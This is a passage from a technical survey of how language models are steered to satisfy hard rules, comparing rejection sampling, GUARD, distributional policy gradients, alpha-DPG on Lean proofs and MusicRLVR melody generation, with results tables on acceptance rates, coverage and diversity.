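| Base model | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.5 | 0 bits |
| Model trained towards g | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.003 bits |
| Model with a poor prompt | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.52 bits |

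The last two models need equally few draws, but the prompted one produces CC far too often, and discarding its failed draws does not correct that.

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on the two rules described earlier. For 30-token texts containing "amazing", training raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, cutting the average number of draws from 435 to 2.4. For stories that start badly but must end with a happy sentence, the rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, and the average number of draws fell from 200 to about 3.3.

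They compared three ways of obtaining q. Adding an instruction to the prompt required no training but moved the outputs far from g. Fine-tuning on filtered samples aims to minimize the same divergence as distributional policy gradients, but all its samples come from the base model. For "amazing", 800,000 draws would yield only about 1,840 texts to learn from, and fine-tuning eventually stopped improving. Distributional policy gradients kept improving because each better version of q produced more valid samples.

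Kim and colleagues got the best results by combining methods. They first drew 10,000 texts with the instruction in the prompt, fine-tuned on those that passed, and then switched to distributional policy gradients without the instruction. The prompt provided enough valid samples early on, and the later training corrected most of the distortion the prompt had caused. For "amazing", this version had both a higher acceptance rate and a lower divergence from g than every fine-tuned version.

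The diversity scores follow the same pattern. Lower numbers mean more variety.

| | Self-BLEU, two-token sequences | Self-BLEU, five-token sequences | Average similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": g | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| "Amazing": GUARD with training | 0.342 | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| "Amazing": prompt and rejection | 0.438 | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending: g | 0.744 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
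| Happy ending: GUARD with training | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Happy ending: prompt and rejection | 0.827 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

Training reduced diversity only slightly relative to g, while prompting reduced it a lot. The prompted stories also turned cheerful too early, although the rule applied only to the last sentence.

GUARD is not exact. In principle, a Markov chain that uses the trained model to propose outputs could remove the remaining error. But each move takes at least as much computation as a full run of rejection sampling, and Kim and colleagues found that the chain converged too slowly to be practical.

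### Precision and coverage in mathematical proofs

Language-model developers now widely use yes-or-no tests as training rewards, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) argues that such training should target g, the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. As shown earlier, training with a small KL penalty already aims close to g. The paper attributes the loss of diversity to how training measures the model's distance from the target. Reward training implicitly uses KL(q‖g), which heavily penalizes invalid outputs but only mildly penalizes leaving out valid ones. Distributional policy gradients use KL(g‖q), which penalizes those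 omissions heavily.

One of their examples has three possible outputs, the second of which is invalid, so g is 50%, 0%, 50%. One model gives these outputs probabilities of 33%, 34% and 33%, and another gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. By KL(g‖q), the first model is closer to g, although it breaks the rule a third of the time. A measure midway between KL(g‖q) and KL(q‖g) ranks the second closer. If a filter will check the outputs anyway, the first model is the better choice, because filtering leaves its two valid outputs equally likely, as in g, while filtering the second model leaves one output eight times as likely as the other.

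Their method, α-DPG, lets the user choose a point between the two directions. It replaces the ratio g(x)/q(x) in distributional policy gradients with

(g(x)/q(x))¹⁻ᵅ.

At α = 0 this is the original method. As α approaches 1, every valid output gets nearly the same weight, as in ordinary reward training. In the CC and GC example above, the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.9993 and 1.0004 at α = 0.999, so they do almost nothing to restore the proportions.

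They tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. Precision is the success rate of a single attempt, and coverage is the share of theorems proved in at least one of 256 attempts. The last column shows the entropy of the lemmas (previously proved results) that the proofs used.

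| | One attempt | 256 attempts | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 6.0 bits |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 3.7 bits |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 5.7 bits |
| GRPO with extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 4.7 bits |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 5.6 bits |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 4.6 bits |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 3.7 bits |

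GRPO without a penalty made single attempts more reliable, but the base model overtook it at 16 attempts and solved 11 more theorems in 256 attempts. On one theorem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Many theorems that were moderately hard for the base model became easy, while others could no longer be solved in the same number of attempts.

Training can avoid this loss of diversity. A strong KL penalty or extra credit for unlikely proofs kept coverage within one theorem of the base model's. With α = 0.96, the model solved about as many theorems as plain GRPO in a single attempt and ten more in 256 attempts. A difference of a few theorems means little in a test of 200, so the gain of four theorems at α = 0.25 is weak evidence that training can increase coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their results come mainly from one task and one model.

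None of the trained models guarantees a valid proof, so a user would still run the Lean checker on every attempt and keep the first proof that passes. The base model's second column is therefore also the result of rejection sampling with up to 256 draws. With enough draws, filtering the base model solved more theorems than filtering the GRPO model.

### Rewards for eight musical rules

Musical rules can serve as rewards for today's language models too, ten years after RL Tuner. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, trained models to write melodies in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters in plain text. A prompt may combine rules about the following:

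- key
- metre
- number of bars
- range of pitches
- final note
- permitted note lengths
- largest leap
- form, such as AABA, where sections with the same letter must be identical and sections with different letters must differ

A program checks each rule. Most checks are simple, but checking the key is harder because a model could label a tune "G major" and write it in another key. The program therefore requires the right label and analyses the notes. It accepts the relative key, such as E minor for G major, because the two use the same notes. Even so, its analysis did not match the labels for 11% of a sample of Irish tunes.

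Their method, MusicRLVR, first applies a validity gate. Text that does not parse as music gets no reward, and neither does a tune with chords, repeat signs, fewer than eight notes or fewer than four bars. A tune that passes the gate earns

0.7 · (average score over the requested rules) + 0.3 if it satisfies all of them.

Each rule scores 1 or 0, except form, which gives partial credit for each bar that matches as required. Without the gate, a fragment of a few notes could earn credit for staying in key and in range. When Liu and Tang gave partial credit to tunes that the gate rejects, the share of requests satisfied fell from 58.0% to 53.4%.

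Partial credit addresses a weakness of yes-or-no rewards in GRPO. If all the tunes in a group fail, their rewards all equal the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them. In the first 50 updates, this share of groups with no signal was 55% with a yes-or-no reward and 31% with partial credit.

Every fully valid tune earns 1, so at the ideal optimum the valid tunes for a prompt would keep their original proportions despite the partial credit. Failures would also be very rare. A tune that misses one of four simple rules earns 0.525, and with the KL penalty set to 0.04, the formula for a penalised reward would cut its probability relative to a valid tune by a factor of over 100,000. The actual results fell far short of this ideal, though the formula applies only roughly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

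Liu and Tang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 updates, with at most three rules per prompt. The table shows how often a single tune satisfied every rule in its prompt when each model generated its most probable token at every step.

| | One to four rules | Four rules | Form plus other rules | All 2,180 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, untrained | 16.0% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
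| Llama 70B, untrained | 38.0% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| MiniMax-M3, untrained | 36.7% | 10.0% | 0.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on Irish tunes | 47.7% | 23.1% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on its own valid tunes | 54.3% | 16.3% | 75.8% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 4B, yes-or-no reward | 79.7% | 46.9% | 90.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen 4B, MusicRLVR | 80.7% | 57.5% | 96.7% | 58.0% |

Reward training with GRPO did much better than fine-tuning on filtered samples, even though both started from 14,400 generated tunes. Fine-tuning could use only one valid tune per prompt, and most prompts produced none, so it had only 773 examples. GRPO also drew its later samples from a model that had already improved, the same advantage that distributional policy gradients had in Kim and colleagues' tests.

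The advantage of partial credit over a yes-or-no reward is statistically significant across all 2,180 requests but not on the first set alone. Each row for a trained model comes from one training run. Small numerical differences can also change the output even without random sampling. When Liu and Tang evaluated the same trained model twice, one score changed by four percentage points.

The trained model still fails over 40% of all requests. In the first set it failed 58 of 300. Of those 58 tunes, 48 missed only one rule, but an application that needs all the rules satisfied would still have to reject them.

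### Filtering and training on the same musical rules

Liu and Tang also compared training with filtering directly. For each of the 300 requests with one to four rules, they drew 64 random tunes from every model and calculated how often at least one tune in 1, 8 or 64 draws would pass. This is the success rate of a filter limited to that many draws.

| | 1 draw | 8 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
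| Qwen 4B, untrained | 13.2% | 39.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on Irish tunes | 41.7% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen 4B, MusicRLVR | 77.8% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on Irish tunes, then MusicRLVR | 65.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 8B, untrained | 13.5% | 39.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen 8B, MusicRLVR | 66.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |

Filtering 64 tunes from the untrained 4B model did worse than drawing a single tune from the trained one. The untrained model's acceptance rate averaged 13.2% but varied greatly between requests. If the rate had been 13.2% for every request, 64 draws would almost always have included a valid tune, but for more than a third of requests none of the 64 was valid. Rejection sampling without a limit would take extremely long on those requests.

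These results differ from those for Lean, where the untrained model eventually overtook the one trained with GRPO. Before training, the Lean model already succeeded in more than half of its single attempts, so it had less room to improve. The untrained music models may need more than 64 draws to catch up, since the gap for the 8B model narrowed from 53 points to 11. Liu and Tang also used a KL penalty, whereas the GRPO model that lost coverage in Lean had none.

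With 64 draws, the model that Liu and Tang fine-tuned on Irish tunes before reward training scored best, finding a valid tune for every request. Fine-tuning on Irish tunes alone was much less reliable than MusicRLVR alone in a single attempt, but overtook it somewhere between 8 and 64 draws. In music, as in proofs, a model that is more reliable per draw can therefore be less useful under a filter. It makes sense for a developer who will run a filter anyway to compare models at the number of draws the application allows.

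The comparison did not include a mask, which could enforce most of these rules directly because a small automaton can count bars and beats or check a leap. For the form rule, a program could copy the earlier bars, though Rivaud and colleagues' work on repetition shows why the proportions would then be hard to get right. The check for musical key depends on all the notes and would probably have to wait until the end.

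### Variety in the trained model's tunes

Liu and Tang measured variety within each tune, and the results were mixed. The table covers 332 requests that had no rule about form, because such rules require repetition. The last two rows cover only the first eight bars of each tune.

| | Untrained Qwen 4B | MusicRLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of note names | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| Tunes made up mostly of repeated notes | 12.3% | 2.1% |
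| Different bars as a share of all bars | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| Different four-note patterns as a share of all patterns | 56.2% | 44.2% |

The trained model used a slightly wider range of notes and seldom kept repeating a single note, but it repeated whole bars and short patterns more often. Repeating a bar is a safe way to satisfy rules about metre and note lengths, because a bar that passes once will pass again. The early programs for the Illiac had a similar problem with repeated single notes. Irish folk tunes scored much higher on variety of bars than the output of either model.

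These figures do not show whether the model would write many different tunes for the same prompt. The closest evidence comes from an earlier run that started from the model fine-tuned on Irish tunes. Given 220 different prompts, the model wrote 167 distinct tunes before reward training and 182 after it. So reward training does not always make outputs more alike, although it is easier for a model to produce distinct tunes from different prompts than from one prompt repeated.

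### Steering by a score without training

Best-of-n sampling applies a reward without changing the model. The program draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is a yes-or-no rule and the program chooses at random among the outputs that pass, this is rejection sampling with a limit of n attempts, except that the program returns an invalid output when every draw fails.

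With a score that varies continuously, best-of-n moves the distribution further from the base model as n grows. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u between 0 and 1 be an output's position in that ranking, with 1 as the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall at any position, while the best of n has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of that density, which works out to

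log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, the divergence is 4.6 bits. Ties between outputs can only reduce it, so the formula is an upper bound. This bound limits how much best-of-n can achieve with a rare rule. The distribution of texts containing "amazing" is almost 9 bits away from the base model, so the best of 64 draws would contain the word only about 14% of the time.

Selecting by a score can reduce diversity more than filtering by a rule. Under a rule, the divergence never exceeds −log Z, however large n is, because the program treats all valid outputs alike. If the program selects by a continuous score instead, the divergence keeps growing with n and the program returns an ever narrower set of top-scoring outputs. A score that only counts satisfied rules behaves like a rule once some draws satisfy them all.

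Value-guided decoding applies the reward one token at a time. A second network, trained on finished outputs and their rewards, estimates the final reward for each partial output, and the program favours tokens that lead to high estimates. If the reward is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, the exact value of a partial output is its future validity, v. A learned network only estimates v, and a wrong estimate can do more harm than having none, as in Pachet's example.

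Many guidance methods add a bonus to each token's score instead of multiplying by v. They draw tokens with probability proportional to p(a | s) · exp(V(sa)/b), where V is the estimate and b controls the strength. Because the exponential is never zero, these methods can still choose a forbidden token. Suppose the model gives a forbidden token a probability of 90% and the only allowed token 10%. If V is 0 for the forbidden token and 1 for the allowed one, and b is 0.2, the program still chooses the forbidden token about 6% of the time. A mask or a final check can restore the guarantee, and the guidance may then still reduce dead ends or rejected outputs.

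Similar guidance works for diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up over many steps. In 2024 Yujia Huang and colleagues used it to impose rules on symbolic music, such as a chord progression or a density of notes. At each step, the program draws several slightly cleaner versions, predicts the finished piece from each, and continues with the version whose prediction comes closest to satisfying the rules. It needs only a score for each prediction, so unlike Lattner and colleagues' 2016 method, it can use rules that have no gradient. But the predictions are rough in the early steps and the number of candidates is limited, so the finished piece can still break a rule.

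### The cost of changing the rule

A filter's rule is written in a program, while a trained model usually gets its rule from the prompt, so the prompt's wording affects how well the model follows the rule. Liu and Tang's trained model satisfied 90.0% of 400 simpler requests, but only 77.7% when they reworded the rules. When they translated the 300 mixed requests into Chinese, its score fell from 80.7% to 55.3%. Training with several English wordings nearly eliminated the loss from rewording, but lowered the score on the mixed requests to 74.0%.

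Values not seen in training are harder still for the model, which had trained on four common metres and on tunes of 8, 12 or 16 bars. It satisfied every rule on 28.7% of requests that included an unfamiliar metre, such as 5/4, and on 18.1% of those with an unfamiliar length. The untrained model scored zero, so the training did carry over to some extent. An automaton that counts beats or bars can be adapted to a new metre or length by replacing one number.

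Training a model to follow a single fixed rule saves draws overall only if the application needs many outputs. In Kim and colleagues' "amazing" test, training used 800,000 draws and then saved about 433 per text, so it took about 1,850 texts to offset the training draws, not counting the work of updating the model. In the story test, training used up to 1.5 million draws and saved about 197 per story, so offsetting them took up to about 7,600 stories.

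For a rule about grammar, CARS can raise the acceptance rate within about 100 samples while remaining exact, so training is harder to justify. But CARS learns little from rules like the one about "amazing", where a trained model followed by rejection has the clearest advantage.
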